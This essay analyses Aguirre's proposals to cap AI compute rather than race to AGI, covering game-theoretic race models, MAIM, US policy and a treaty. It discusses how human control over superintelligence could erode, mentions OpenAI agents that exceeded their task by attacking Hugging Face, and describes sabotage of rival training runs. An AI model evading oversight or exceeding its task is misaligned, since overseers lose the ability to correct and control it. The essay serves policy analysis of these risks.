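Aguirre could answer that reorganisation matters less for AGI than for any other technology, because a system that could learn a job, attend meetings and correct its own mistakes would fit into a company much as a new employee does. Narayanan replies that people also expected electric motors to be a drop-in replacement for steam engines, and they weren't. His comparison is persuasive for current agents, which still need considerable human help, but weaker for a system that could redesign the company itself. He also makes an exception for a future break with the past, such as recursive self-improvement,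 which is the event Aguirre most wants to prevent.

Competition could also shorten the process. The essay series The Intelligence Curse predicts that companies will replace junior staff first and then more senior staff, because a company that keeps its people will lose to one that doesn't. The results for young workers are consistent with the first step, but so far there is no sign that companies are replacing senior staff.

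### What waiting would cost

Aguirre calls slower medical progress "a real cost", but he thinks scientists with good tools can make much of the same progress without AGI. AlphaFold is a good example. Even an AGI would have to wait for patients to respond in clinical trials. But the most impressive mathematical results of 2026 came from general frontier models, not narrow tools, so a low compute cap might well delay some discoveries.

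"Keep the Future Human" argues that delaying AGI would sacrifice little, because once AGI is safe "almost everyone will still get to reap the rewards". But about 60 million people die each year, and those who die during the delay would get none of them.

If AGI would prevent a tenth of all deaths, then in each year of delay 6 million people would die whom it would have saved, or 0.075% of the about 8 billion people alive. On a rough calculation that counts only lives, the delay would be worthwhile if each year of it reduced the risk of human extinction by more than 0.075 percentage points. If AGI would prevent nearly all deaths, including those from ageing, each year would have to reduce the risk by about 0.75 points. Over 20 years, the total reduction would have to be 1.5 points in the first case and 15 in the second.

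Someone who thinks AGI built now would carry a 20% risk, and that 20 years of research could remove most of it, should support a 20-year delay whether AGI's medical benefits would be modest or large. Someone who puts the risk at 5% should support the delay only if those benefits would be modest. People who disagree about Aguirre's plan may simply estimate these numbers differently, especially how much safer each year of research would make AGI.

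The economist Charles Jones found that the answer also depends on how much people value getting richer. In a 2024 paper, he asked how long people should use AI before stopping permanently if it raised growth to 10% a year but brought a 1% risk of extinction each year. If each doubling of income is worth the same to people, they should continue for 40 years, which would make them about 55 times richer and carry a one-in-three chance of extinction. If extra income loses its value faster, as many economists assume, they should stop after four or five years. Jones also found that people should accept much more risk if AI would extend their lives, since they would then be weighing the risk of dying against the chance to live longer.

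The philosopher Nick Bostrom took the second consideration further in a 2026 paper on the best timing for superintelligence. He compared building it to risky surgery for an otherwise fatal condition, since everyone alive will die eventually. If superintelligence could keep people as healthy as 20-year-olds, with a life expectancy of about 1,400 years, a person with 40 years left would live longer on average even if building it carried a 97% risk of death (0.03 × 1,400 = 42). Bostrom's more realistic models discount distant years and allow safety research to reduce the risk over time. Under many assumptions, he recommends moving quickly to AGI and then pausing briefly before full deployment.

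Bostrom's pause, which would come once the system exists, is nearly the opposite of Aguirre's plan to stop before AGI is built. The pause would let researchers study the actual system. But a company or country would have to stop just when the system was most valuable, and Aguirre doubts that competitors under pressure would do so. Bostrom also counts only people already alive. In 2003, when he counted all future generations, he concluded that reducing the risk of extinction by one percentage point would be worth a delay of more than ten million years.

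Delaying AGI would hurt some people more than others. Old and seriously ill people have the most to lose, because they are the least likely to live to see AGI. Young people have more time to wait, and would lose more years of life in a catastrophe. Workers who depend on their wages gain more from a delay than people who own shares in AI companies. Poor countries might benefit most from cheap expert medicine and teaching, but AI tools could provide much of that if somebody paid to deliver them.

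### Sharing the gains

Aguirre expects even Tool AI to displace workers, so he wants governments to redistribute its gains. He suggests giving everyone regular payments (a universal basic income) or a stake in productive property (universal basic assets). He also hopes society will come to value and reward work that is hard to automate. A government could start on all of this without adopting the compute cap or the rest of the plan.

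Basic income is simple but expensive. Paying $1,000 a month to each of about 260 million American adults would cost about $3.1 trillion a year, roughly a tenth of US output. The toy economy could afford this at b = 0.9, where the owners of capital receive nine tenths of income. It would be much harder now, while workers still receive most income, because the tax would fall mainly on the people the payments are meant to help.

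Aguirre suggests that governments tax AI companies and invest some of the money in a fund that holds their shares and pays dividends to everyone. Alaska has run a similar scheme with oil money since 1982. If an American fund owned a fifth of AI companies worth $10 trillion and paid out 4% of its value a year, each resident would receive about $235 a year, far too little to replace a salary. But if the companies made trillions of dollars by replacing workers, their shares would rise sharply and the dividend would automatically rise with them. The fund would therefore work as insurance against AGI, provided the government bought the shares while workers still had enough political power to demand it.

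His other proposal, "data dignity", would pay royalties to people whose data AI companies use for training. It is the weakest of the three remedies for job loss. If companies paid a tenth of $200 billion in revenue to a billion people who had written something online, each person would get $20. Larger payments to major contributors would reward authors and programmers but do little for a receptionist whose job disappears. Companies would also have to trace which data had helped which model, which is already a problem in compute accounting, and they could pay less by training on text from their own models.

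All three ideas work best in countries that can tax the AI companies. A call-centre worker in Manila who lost her job to an American company's AI would receive nothing from an American fund. Aguirre acknowledges in a note that only some governments could set up such a fund, and mentions a more radical option, a single fund owned jointly by all of humanity. He doesn't say who would collect the money for it.

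## The argument that racing to AGI weakens the racers' security

A government could accept the whole economic case for tools and still build AGI for fear that a rival would build it first. Countries usually justify the race by economic growth and scientific leadership, but Aguirre thinks the stronger motive is military. He writes that some security leaders privately see AGI as perhaps the greatest change in warfare since nuclear weapons and worry less about the risks than about "how do we get this first?" He gives no source for these private views.

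Aguirre argues that even the winner of a race to AGI would gain nothing lasting, because no state could control the AGI it had built. Governments often accept danger when they expect to gain from it, so warning them of the risks wouldn't be enough to deter them.

### Four ways a race can end

In *Keep the Future Human*, Aguirre sees four possible outcomes if a company, perhaps working with its government, is visibly close to building AI that can rapidly improve itself.

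National governments could stop their own companies from racing, but stopping countries would take unprecedented coordination or outside force. Each country can also argue that a rival might rush ahead. Americans point to China, the Chinese to the United States, and Europeans and Indians to both. Aguirre thinks companies use this argument to avoid regulation. He points out that Meta has said America must secure its lead in AI, but also that Meta should release its most powerful models openly, which would give them to America's rivals.

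Or one party might win. Having an obedient AGI first isn't enough, because the others will soon have one too unless the winner stops them. Using military superiority to stop them would mean war, Aguirre says, and a cyberattack would escalate to war. He calls it "magical thinking" to hope that an AGI could simply persuade the others to stop, and he finds buying them out no more plausible. Meanwhile, the losing governments, several of which have nuclear weapons, would see that they were about to lose their power and would have strong reason to steal or destroy the winner's system.

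If the racers chose destruction, they might wreck each other's capacity to race, perhaps starting by sabotaging training runs or attacking chip factories. Aguirre expects the attacks to continue until the racers can no longer race or can no longer attack. Because each side believes its survival is at stake, he expects a catastrophic war either way.

The remaining possibility is that several parties reach superintelligence at about the same time. Because hurried developers neglect control, he expects the AI systems to end up in charge. If people did keep some control, several hostile parties would each have extremely powerful capabilities, which he says "looks like war again".

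Aguirre is too quick to rule out peace between powers that keep control of their AI systems. The United States and the Soviet Union each had thousands of nuclear warheads for decades and never fought each other directly. A similar tense peace would be possible if neither side's AI could disarm the other side. His case against this outcome therefore depends heavily on his claim that control would fail.

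He takes some hope from the end of the Cold War. He says both superpowers came to understand that a nuclear attack would be disastrous for the attacker even if nobody fired back, because of its effects on the climate, and that major arms reductions followed. He wants governments to see that the AI race is equally unwinnable. But each side's scientists could study the climate effects for themselves, and there is no comparable calculation of how likely people are to lose control of an AGI.

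### Why the winner would not keep control

Aguirre developed this claim in a later essay, *Control Inversion* (2025). He defines meaningful control as people's ability to understand what a system is doing, change its goals, set limits on its behaviour, override its decisions and shut it down in an emergency. He then gives three arguments that nobody could have this kind of control over a superintelligence.

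"Keep the Future Human" argues that control is adversarial because the people restraining a system are in conflict with something faster and better at strategy than they are. They should expect to lose, however strong their initial restraints.

His next argument applies even if the system wants what its owners want. In his analogy, a chief executive lives at a fiftieth of the speed of her company. While she sleeps for eight hours, 400 hours pass for the company, or ten working weeks. Her staff can't wait that long for decisions. Clark (2025), in *Import AI 435*, describes how well-meaning employees find ways around her until the company can run without her. Jack Clark co-founded Anthropic, one of the companies in the race, and he calls the analogy "quite persuasive".

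Finally, Aguirre argues that competition rewards those who delegate more decisions to AI, and that autonomous systems may spread beyond anyone's reach. He also expects AGI to become superintelligence faster than most people assume, which would leave developers little time to work out better controls.

He concludes that AI increasingly absorbs power as it becomes more autonomous, whereas a tool gives power to its user. Winning the race to superintelligence would only determine which country introduced "an uncontrollable power into the world". *Keep the Future Human* makes the point in terms a government might find more alarming, arguing that if humanity loses control to AI, the US government loses control of the United States and the Communist Party loses control of China.

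The slow executive example illustrates well how oversight can fail without malice, but it is less convincing as proof that all five abilities would disappear. She couldn't follow her company's daily business, but she could still have a switch that shut it down. She would struggle to know when to use it, because her company goes through a year in about a week of her time. Aguirre also concedes that there might be a technical route to controlled superintelligence, through formally verified systems that developers expanded gradually and with extreme care. He thinks this would require reversing nearly all of the industry's current priorities, which a race makes less likely.

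Aguirre's argument applies much better to superintelligence than to AGI. A government that built a roughly human-level system, kept it under control and stopped there would gain real power, at least for a while. To show that it would gain nothing, he also needs his claim that competition and self-improvement would soon push the system past that level.

A racing government might also accept a system it couldn't control if it believed the system shared its values. *Control Inversion* distinguishes control from alignment. A perfectly aligned superintelligence would do everything its makers would have wanted, but it would make the decisions itself, so the government would no longer have the power it had raced to win.

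### Other arguments against the race

Max Tegmark, who co-founded FLI with Aguirre, made a similar case in October 2024 in response to Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic. Amodei had proposed that a coalition of democracies use AI to gain robust military superiority and then offer other countries a share of the benefits. He called this an "entente" strategy, after the word for an alliance, and Tegmark called it the "entente delusion". Tegmark argued that developers were closer to building AGI than to knowing how to control it, so the coalition would be in a suicide race. By this argument, it is in each government's own interest to stop its companies from building AGI.

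People who want to race to AGI usually believe that superintelligence would give its first owner a decisive military advantage, even over nuclear powers. In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2024) accept this for the sake of argument and try to argue from it against racing.

If a system could cancel a rival's nuclear deterrent, the rival would have a strong reason to attack the project's data centres before the system was complete, perhaps with a limited strike that it hoped wouldn't start a full war. If the rival could steal the project's research instead, it would keep pace, and the expensive lead would disappear. Securing the research against theft would therefore make an attack more likely. Katzke and Futerman also argue that an advantage this large probably requires a sudden jump in capability, because rivals could keep up with slow progress. A sudden jump would also give developers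 the least time to adapt their methods of control.

"Keep the Future Human" also warns of a danger inside the winning country. Whoever controlled a system that could defeat any foreign army, whether a company, a project leader or part of the security establishment, would have the same advantage over fellow citizens and could stage a coup. An American victory might therefore destroy the liberal democracy that Americans had raced to protect. This danger exists even if the AI never escapes human control, so it should worry even people who are confident that engineers can prevent such an escape.

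Katzke and Futerman assume a decisive advantage, so their argument has little force against someone who expects AI to improve armies gradually. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, describe dangers that don't require one. Faster warfare leaves leaders less time to decide in a crisis, and a weaker nuclear power might let a machine decide when to launch, for which the Soviet "dead hand" system is a precedent. AI is harder to count than missiles, so two states might each believe they would win a war. A state might also enter a confrontation unaware that hackers had already compromised its systems.

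In March 2025, Center for AI Safety director Dan Hendrycks, former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and Scale AI founder Alexandr Wang published *Superintelligence Strategy*, which argues that the threat of sabotage could keep the peace. It describes a balance called Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM, in which any state that bids for dominance through AI has its project disabled by rivals. They could begin with spying and covert interference in training, move on to cyberattacks on power and cooling, and finally bomb the data centres. Because every state knows this, none should expect its bid to succeed. *Superintelligence Strategy* therefore opposes an American Manhattan Project for AGI, which would be hard to hide and would provoke sabotage. In *On MAIM and Superintelligence Strategy*, Zvi Mowshowitz agrees with the paper's starting point, that imminent superintelligence would threaten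 the power of everyone who wasn't developing it.

MAIM relies on the same attacks that Aguirre expects to lead to war. Under nuclear deterrence, a state threatens to retaliate after an attack that everyone can see, but under MAIM it has to strike first, based on intelligence about how close a rival's project is to a dangerous level. If its spies are wrong, it may attack an ordinary data centre or wait too long. Better algorithms would also make dangerous projects smaller and easier to hide. Still, states may threaten sabotage whether or not anyone recommends it, and the threat might persuade a government to negotiate.

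| | What goes wrong in a race | What they recommend |
|---|---|---|
| Aguirre | Nobody controls the result | Stop domestic development, then agree internationally |
| Tegmark | Nobody controls the result | National safety standards, adopted out of self-interest |
| Katzke and Futerman | War, loss of control or the end of democracy | An agreement that each side can verify |
| Rendall and colleagues | A rival overtakes, war starts or control fails | Safety work at home and with rivals, without provoking a race |
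| Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang | Rivals sabotage the leader | Deter bids for dominance and keep competing in other ways |

All of them reject a crash programme to reach superintelligence before China. They disagree most about whether states can live with continuing competition. Hendrycks and his co-authors think states can if threats keep the competition within limits, while Aguirre thinks competition pushes everyone through the Gates.

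### A worked game

A simple game can show what the argument depends on. Suppose two countries each choose whether to race to AGI, with illustrative payoffs. If both stay out, each scores 0. If one gets a controlled lead, it scores +10 and its rival scores −10. If anyone loses control of AGI, both score −100.

Let p be the chance of keeping control when only one country races. Racing alone is then worth

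10p − 100(1 − p) = 110p − 100

This is positive only if p is above 100/110, or about 91%. If both race, the chance of keeping control is lower because each has less time for safety. If they are also equally likely to win, the +10 and −10 cancel out on average, leaving only the risk of disaster.

The table gives one country's score under three sets of beliefs. In each heading, the first percentage is the chance of keeping control when one country races, and the second is the chance when both race.

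| This country | Its rival | 95% / 90% | 85% / 80% | 50% / 40% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stays out | Stays out | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Races | Stays out | +4.5 | −6.5 | −45 |
| Stays out | Races | −14.5 | −23.5 | −55 |
| Races | Races | −10 | −20 | −60 |

At 95% and 90%, each country does better by racing, whatever its rival does (4.5 is more than 0, and −10 is more than −14.5). Both therefore race and score −10, although both would have preferred mutual restraint, which scores 0. This is a prisoner's dilemma, and good intentions won't solve it, because each country gains by breaking a promise to hold back.

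At 85% and 80%, a country does best to stay out of the race if its rival stays out, and to join if its rival has already started. Game theorists call this a trust dilemma. Katzke and Futerman think the real situation is one, so the main task is to give each side good evidence that the other is holding back.

At 50% and 40%, staying out is best even if the rival races. A second racer would only make disaster more likely, so each country would hold back without a treaty. Tegmark assumes something close to this case when he argues from self-interest.

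A government could move from one game to another just by changing its estimate of how hard AGI is to control. Two generals who agreed about everything else would reach opposite conclusions about racing if one believed the 95% figures and the other the 50% ones, so much of the dispute about racing is about that estimate.

Even a country that is pessimistic about control may do better by joining a race. With these scores, it should join a race its rival has already started if the chance of control with two racers is more than nine tenths of the chance with one. If the chance were 50% with one and 48% with two, joining would be slightly better, because most of the danger would exist anyway. A country may also do better by joining if it fears its rival's victory almost as much as extinction. If it scored a rival's controlled lead at −90 instead of −10, and the chance of control were 50% with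 one racer and 40% with two, it would still not start a race, but it would now join one, since joining scores −76 and staying out −95.

Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race*, analyse a fuller version of this game. Aguirre is one of the co-authors. Their model adds the gap in ability between the leader and the country behind, the size of the winner's advantage, and uncertainty about whether anyone can build superintelligence at all. A state can race, which carries a 15% risk of catastrophe, or pause, which removes the risk but slows the state down. They find four kinds of situation:

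- In "safe harmony", catastrophe would cost so much that both states pause.
- In "trust", each pauses if it expects the other to.
- In "preemption", both race even though they know it may ruin them. This is most likely when the two are nearly level.
- In "subversion", the leader pauses, and the country behind races because it sees a chance to overtake.

Subversion can't arise in the simple game, which treats the countries as equals. It suggests that the leader's caution could tempt a weaker rival. The model also implies that a smaller prize for winning and more doubt about who can win each make a pause easier to sustain.

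Roussel and colleagues admit that there seems to be limited room for a moratorium now, but they think it is growing as fear of losing control spreads. Much of their evidence is expert statements and polls, such as a 2023 YouGov poll in which 43% of respondents were at least somewhat concerned that AI could cause human extinction. A race depends more directly on what governments believe, and Rendall and colleagues quote President Trump as saying in September 2026, "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!" The 15% risk is also uncertain because it comes from surveys of researchers, who have no experience of superintelligence.

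### The case for racing

In November 2024, the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended a programme like the Manhattan Project "dedicated to racing to and acquiring" AGI. Aguirre notes that the commission's report gives surprisingly little justification for the idea, though better reasons are available elsewhere.

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, argued in 2024 that a country with a comfortable lead could use some of it to make its systems safe, but a country only weeks ahead couldn't. In the game, suppose that a reckless rival will race whatever the United States does, and has a 50% chance of keeping control of its AGI. Staying out is then worth −55. If the United States is certain to arrive first, and uses its lead to raise its own chance of control to 80%, racing is worth 0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 100 = −12, which is far better.

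This works only if the winner then stops the rival, which Aguirre thinks would mean war. If the rival builds its own AGI, the chance that both systems stay under control is 0.8 × 0.5, or 40%. Even if America kept the full benefit of its lead, racing would be worth −56, slightly worse than staying out.

Rivals may also be untrustworthy. Katzke and Futerman give an example of how a cautious government could still decide to race. The government believes it has a 90% chance of controlling superintelligence. It also sees a 20% chance that China will build superintelligence if the government holds back, and it considers a Chinese victory as bad as losing control. It races because doing so lowers the chance of the worst outcome from 20% to 10%. If evidence lowered its estimate of Chinese development below 10%, it would hold back, which helps explain why Katzke and Futerman emphasize verification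 so much.

Roussel and colleagues report a similar objection from the American Enterprise Institute, a conservative research organisation, which warns that a moratorium in one country would "hand an enormous advantage to China". The institute points to Eddie Wu, chief executive of the Chinese company Alibaba, who announced a roadmap to superintelligence with more than $53 billion of investment. Rendall and colleagues think China doesn't yet appear bent on racing to superintelligence. One company's roadmap doesn't prove them wrong, but US officials have reason to take it seriously because companies also lead the American race.

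Some doubt that AGI would give any country a decisive advantage. Rendall and colleagues cite the political scientist James Fearon, who argues that countermeasures could protect nuclear forces in ways that even superintelligence would struggle to overcome. Others expect spies to erase any lead quickly, or think that new inventions would still have to get through procurement and production. If they are right, there is less to gain from racing, but rivals also have less reason to launch a desperate attack, which somewhat weakens Aguirre's warnings of war. Rendall and colleagues reply that even an unjustified fear of a first strike could make governments quick to attack in a crisis.

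The most awkward objection for Aguirre is that AI has military value well below superintelligence. Each better model can find more flaws in enemy software, plan supplies more efficiently or help steer more drones. A country that secretly trained a model somewhat above the 10²⁷ FLOP cap might gain these advantages with little risk of losing control. The game has a single large prize, so it leaves out these small, fairly safe gains, which are probably the most tempting reason to cheat.

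Katzke and Futerman partly answer this by distinguishing a race to superintelligence from the pursuit of a general technological lead. Much of a country's advantage from AI may come from using it widely, which the caps would allow, but some comes from having the best model. The systems with the greatest known hacking ability in 2026 were general frontier models, so a defence ministry that accepted the caps would have to give up some hacking ability. A government could exempt its armed forces, but the race would then continue in secret military projects.

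### An Apollo project instead of a Manhattan Project

Aguirre doesn't ask security agencies to leave AI alone. The web edition, *Keep The Future Human*, proposes that the US government launch an "Apollo project" for controllable, secure and trustworthy systems. It would have four parts:

- Security mechanisms in AI chips, and the infrastructure to manage computation with them, building on existing export controls and the CHIPS Act, which subsidises American chipmaking.
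- Research on formal verification, so that engineers could prove whether an AI system has a particular feature, such as an off-switch.
- A national effort to make software verifiably secure, with AI tools that rewrite existing programs.
- Public investment in science that uses AI, run by the Department of Energy, the National Science Foundation and the National Institutes of Health.

Aguirre puts the Apollo programme at about $250 billion in 2020 dollars and the Manhattan Project at less than a tenth of that, but he gives no budget for the programme he proposes. He wants government involvement because society has many weak points, and protecting some of them takes national investment and standards. He also argues that any AI used in weapons or military command must be trustworthy, and that current AI isn't.

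Most of this would be worth doing whether or not rivals race. A power grid that runs on verified software is harder to hack, whether the attacker is a criminal, a foreign army or an escaped AI. The programme therefore avoids the main problem of the game, which is having to guess the other side's move. The chip programme would also prepare the controls that the compute caps need. But secure software wouldn't stop a rival with new weapons or a much better military planner, so someone who believes in a decisive advantage would see the Apollo project as a useful addition to the race, not a replacement for it.

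Governments have started on several of these parts separately. In November 2025, President Trump ordered the Department of Energy to begin the Genesis Mission, which combines the national laboratories' supercomputers with federal scientific data to train AI models for research. This is close to the public science that Aguirre asked for, although the order compares its urgency to that of the Manhattan Project. DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, has funded tools that translate old C programs into Rust, a language that prevents many common security flaws, but this falls short of proving that the programs are secure. Britain's ARIA funds open tools for writing proofs, and the US Congress has been working on location checks for exported chips.

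None of these efforts replaces the race. The Genesis Mission order calls for AI agents that test hypotheses and automate research, and it sets no limit on their autonomy, generality or intelligence.

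## From a US pause to an international agreement

None of these programmes would prevent a company or a country from starting a training run above Aguirre's cap. An appendix to *Keep the Future Human* gives an example of how governments could get from the present race to an enforced limit, beginning with the United States alone:

1. The president asks companies to pause the largest training runs.
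2. Within about a year, US regulators register large runs and set requirements for AI chips.
3. The chipmaking countries negotiate a treaty and found an international agency.
4. Chips report directly to the agency, which can lower or raise the cap.

### A request from the president

The first stage needs no new law. The president would cite national security and ask every company that is based in the United States, does business there or uses chips made there to "cease and desist" from new training runs that might exceed 10²⁷ FLOP. That would include nearly every frontier developer outside China. The chip condition covers less than it appears to, because TSMC makes most advanced chips in Taiwan. US export law also covers foreign-made chips that depend on American technology, and the request could copy that wording.

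The appendix includes no penalty for a company that refuses, and a request has no legal force. But officials can pressure companies in other ways, as they did in June 2026 when they made Anthropic suspend its most advanced models.

Even companies that want to pause have a reason to hesitate, because competitors who agree to limit what they produce may break antitrust law. The Defense Production Act, a Cold War law, lets the government organise voluntary agreements among competitors and gives the participants a defence against antitrust claims. The government used this power in 2020 to coordinate supplies of medical equipment. The Act may be the firmest legal basis for a pause that companies want but are afraid to arrange themselves.

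The only stated consequence for countries that refuse to take similar steps is that the United States may lift its pause. That threat might worry a rival that fears an American lead. But Aguirre argues that nobody can win the race, and a government that believed him would harm itself by resuming the race. The threat is credible only if the United States is in the trust dilemma, where a country does best to hold back only while its rival does.

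The first two stages could move quickly because they rely on the president, but for the same reason they can't start while he objects. In September 2026, President Trump told the UN General Assembly that his government would encourage superintelligence, "not rein it in", according to Common Dreams' *Sanders, Casar Unveil Bill to Ban AI Superintelligence*. Congress would need two thirds of both chambers to impose a pause over his veto. Nesov expects pretraining runs of 20 times the cap by 2028, before the next president takes office in January 2029.

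### What the companies offer

Some of the companies that would receive such a request now say they want to slow down. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) argued that companies must improve their models more slowly so that work on safety can keep up. According to the Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*, his two reasons are that AI has begun to help build its successors and that OpenAI's agents went beyond their task when they attacked Hugging Face. He thinks an extra year or two before models reach critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk.

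Amodei proposes three steps. Each frontier company would give outside evaluators employee-level access to check whether it trains and releases models as it claims. Companies in democratic countries would then agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress, though he says some of this coordination is legally difficult and needs government support. Finally, democratic governments would seek an understanding with their rivals. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, agreed that frontier AI development needs to be paced.

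Amodei says pacing doesn't mean halting training, and his steps don't include a FLOP limit, so a company could follow all of them and still exceed Aguirre's cap. But his evaluators could trace the teacher models and synthetic data behind a new model, which meters on chips track poorly.

Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) added principles for legislation in November. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, reports that Amodei regards the principles as a minimum and opposes a federal law that would broadly override the states. Mowshowitz objects that the approach assumes careful companies can make the risks acceptable, and that Anthropic is still racing to superintelligence while it tries to set a good example. Aguirre would share that objection, because he wants developers to stay below a line until they can prove that crossing it is safe, while Amodei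 wants them to cross it more carefully.

Meta, OpenAI and Anthropic have also said they would halt or pause development if their technology outgrew their safeguards, according to Bernie Sanders's Senate office. Each company decides for itself whether that has happened, so competitors can't rely on these promises.

### Registration and the chip requirements

In the second stage, an executive order or an existing agency would require companies to register every training run above 10²⁵ FLOP. Chipmakers that operate in the United States or do business with its government would have to build in the controls Aguirre describes. Any fast-connected cluster above 10¹⁸ FLOP/s would then need regular permission from a remote governor.

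An executive order is a weak basis for rules this demanding. President Biden's 2023 order required reports on training runs above 10²⁶ FLOP, and Trump revoked it on his first day back in office. The government has legal authority over chip exports, but it is much less clear which existing law would let it limit computation in private data centres inside the US. Companies would probably sue to block such an order. An act of Congress would be much harder for a court or a new president to undo.

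Current US policy runs counter to a pause. Executive Order 14409 rules out mandatory licensing before companies release new models, according to The Standard's *Democrat calls for AI development pause and superintelligence ban*. In June 2026, Trump created a voluntary process for developers to share models with the government before release, ExecutiveGov's *Sanders, Casar Propose Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act* reports.

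On 29 September, Trump and the heads of several companies, including Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Nvidia, signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. According to RedState's *Trump Officially Inaugurates New Era of Super Intelligence* (2026), the companies agreed to monitor their models for dangerous abilities and unintended hacking, have an internal team check these controls, bring in an outside auditor, and make a board committee responsible for fixing problems. The accord doesn't limit compute, and RedState notes that it doesn't specify the standards the auditors will apply.

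Trump also signed an executive order that day, *Inaugurating The Era Of Super Intelligence* (The White House, 2026). It tells federal agencies to write "Super Intelligence" instead of "Artificial Intelligence" in their non-statutory documents, according to the text in Hindustan Times' *Donald Trump issues order ‘inaugurating era of Super Intelligence’*. The order does not regulate any AI system. *Trump orders US agencies to call AI ‘super intelligence’* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Trump's science adviser had 60 days to draft a legal definition.

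The change could still complicate a treaty. The Statement on Superintelligence uses the word for systems far beyond human ability, but official US documents now use it broadly enough to include spam filters. Negotiators could avoid the confusion by defining what they prohibit in FLOP, which is another small advantage of a numerical cap.

### The bills in Congress

In 2025, Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, proposed something close to the second stage. Their Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act would make developers submit any model trained with more than 10²⁶ operations to the Department of Energy for testing before release, and hand over code, training data and weights on request. Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI* adds that only Congress could approve a new definition of the systems covered.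 That protects companies from sudden changes, but the threshold will probably lag behind improvements in algorithms.

The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act goes much further. Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026) calls Senator Bernie Sanders the first prominent American politician to seek an outright ban. He and Representative Greg Casar introduced their bills in September 2026. According to The Standard, the House version would pause work on unreleased and existing systems trained with at least 10²⁵ operations until a new Department of Artificial Intelligence was fully staffed and had written safety rules. Companies couldn't train, modify or fine-tune such systems during the pause. GPT-4 used about twice that much compute, so the pause would apply even to models from 2023.

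Aguirre's first stage is far milder than the bill's pause because it doesn't restrict anything below 10²⁷ FLOP. But his cap would remain until governments agreed to lift it, whereas the bill's pause would end once the department was ready. Companies would then need approval to deploy advanced systems, much as they would in RT-3. Tom's Guide's *A new bill could ban powerful AI in the US* reports that the department could also order companies to disconnect a dangerous system from the internet or make it inoperative.

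The permanent part of the bill bans an outcome, so its definition matters most. In Sanders and Casar's one-page summary, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, the definition includes any system that can "match or exceed" human cognitive performance across a broad range of tasks. Aguirre thought in 2023 that GPT-4 already matched ordinary people at this, so a literal reading might ban products that millions of people use. The House bill, as The Standard describes it, covers AI that surpasses human abilities across most fields or could destroy or disempower humanity. That is narrower, but officials would still have to decide which humans to compare a system with. People who recklessly broke certain provisions could go to prison for up to 20 years.

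The Los Angeles Times article *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026) described the bill as unlikely to pass a Republican Congress, though several AI company employees endorsed it. Democrats then won both chambers in November, according to Landes's *Congresswoman Calls for AI Superintelligence Ban*. The bills expire when the new Congress meets in January 2027, so the sponsors will have to reintroduce them, and Trump could still veto them.

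| Step | Does it limit compute? | What it asks for |
|---|---|---|
| Amodei's September essay | No | Outside evaluators, common standards, talks between governments |
| June order on sharing models | No | Voluntary access for the government before release |
| White House Accord | No | Internal controls and outside audits |
| "Super Intelligence" order | No | New terminology |
| Hawley–Blumenthal bill | No, 10²⁶ operations trigger tests | Mandatory testing before release |
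| Sanders–Casar bill | Yes, a temporary pause at 10²⁵ operations | Approval before deployment, a ban on superintelligence, international agreements |

### A treaty on the nuclear model

In the third stage, the United States, China and every other country with advanced chip manufacturing would negotiate an agreement under which each would impose requirements on its own chipmakers at least as strict as the American ones. They would also create an agency like the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects nuclear sites to check that countries aren't diverting material to weapons. Companies would report their computation totals to this agency as well as to national regulators.

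The criterion for membership causes problems. Taiwan makes most of the chips, but China claims Taiwan and would be very unlikely to accept it as a party to a treaty. The IAEA offers a precedent for a workaround, since it has long inspected Taiwan's nuclear sites although Taiwan isn't a member. The Netherlands, home of ASML, makes the chipmaking machines but not the most advanced chips, so a strict reading would exclude it even though it has the supply chain's narrowest bottleneck.

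Aguirre compares AI chips to enriched uranium, but says chips are easier to manage because they can have built-in security controls. IAEA inspectors weigh nuclear material, check it against a country's records, and leave seals and cameras behind. The material is still there when they return. Their standard unit is enough material to make a bomb, which is 8 kilograms for plutonium.

Inspectors can't weigh computation as they can nuclear material, so they would have to count chips and find out what the chips had been used for. They would also have less time. The IAEA aims to detect a diversion of weapon-ready nuclear material within a month, but Colossus 2 could perform 10²⁷ operations in about eight days. A monthly inspector might therefore arrive three weeks after a forbidden run had finished. This is a strong reason for the fourth stage, in which chips report directly to the agency.

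Nuclear history is more discouraging about timing. In 1946 the United States offered to give up its atomic bombs once international controls were working, but the Soviet Union wanted it to give them up first, and the plan failed. Aguirre's first stage avoids that deadlock because the leading country stops before it asks for anything. The IAEA wasn't founded until 1957, twelve years after the first bombs. The Non-Proliferation Treaty, which requires most countries to accept IAEA inspections, took effect in 1970, and China didn't join until 1992.

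A compute treaty could not wait that long. If the compute needed for a given capability kept falling threefold a year, then after twelve years a run that now takes 10²⁷ FLOP would take about 1.9 × 10²¹. A single H100 could do that in about three weeks. Progress may not continue at that rate, but even three years of it would reduce the requirement 27-fold. Governments can act faster after a scare. The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union agreed to ban most nuclear tests in 1963, less than a year after the Cuban missile crisis. They left out underground tests, partly because they couldn't agree on inspections, so the treaty covered tests that each side could detect without them.

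### How much cooperation it needs

Aguirre says that the limits need less international cooperation than one might think, because a few companies control the supply chain for advanced AI chips. He is right about the number of participants, since a handful of governments could regulate nearly all production of these chips. The Non-Proliferation Treaty, by comparison, has about 190 parties.

The nuclear system places the fewest demands on the strongest countries. The Non-Proliferation Treaty lets the United States, Russia, China, Britain and France keep their weapons, and they accept inspections of civilian sites voluntarily. An AI agency would have to start with the United States and China, and both would have to give up something they might otherwise build. Two governments may be easier to bring together than 190, but no higher authority could make either of them sign.

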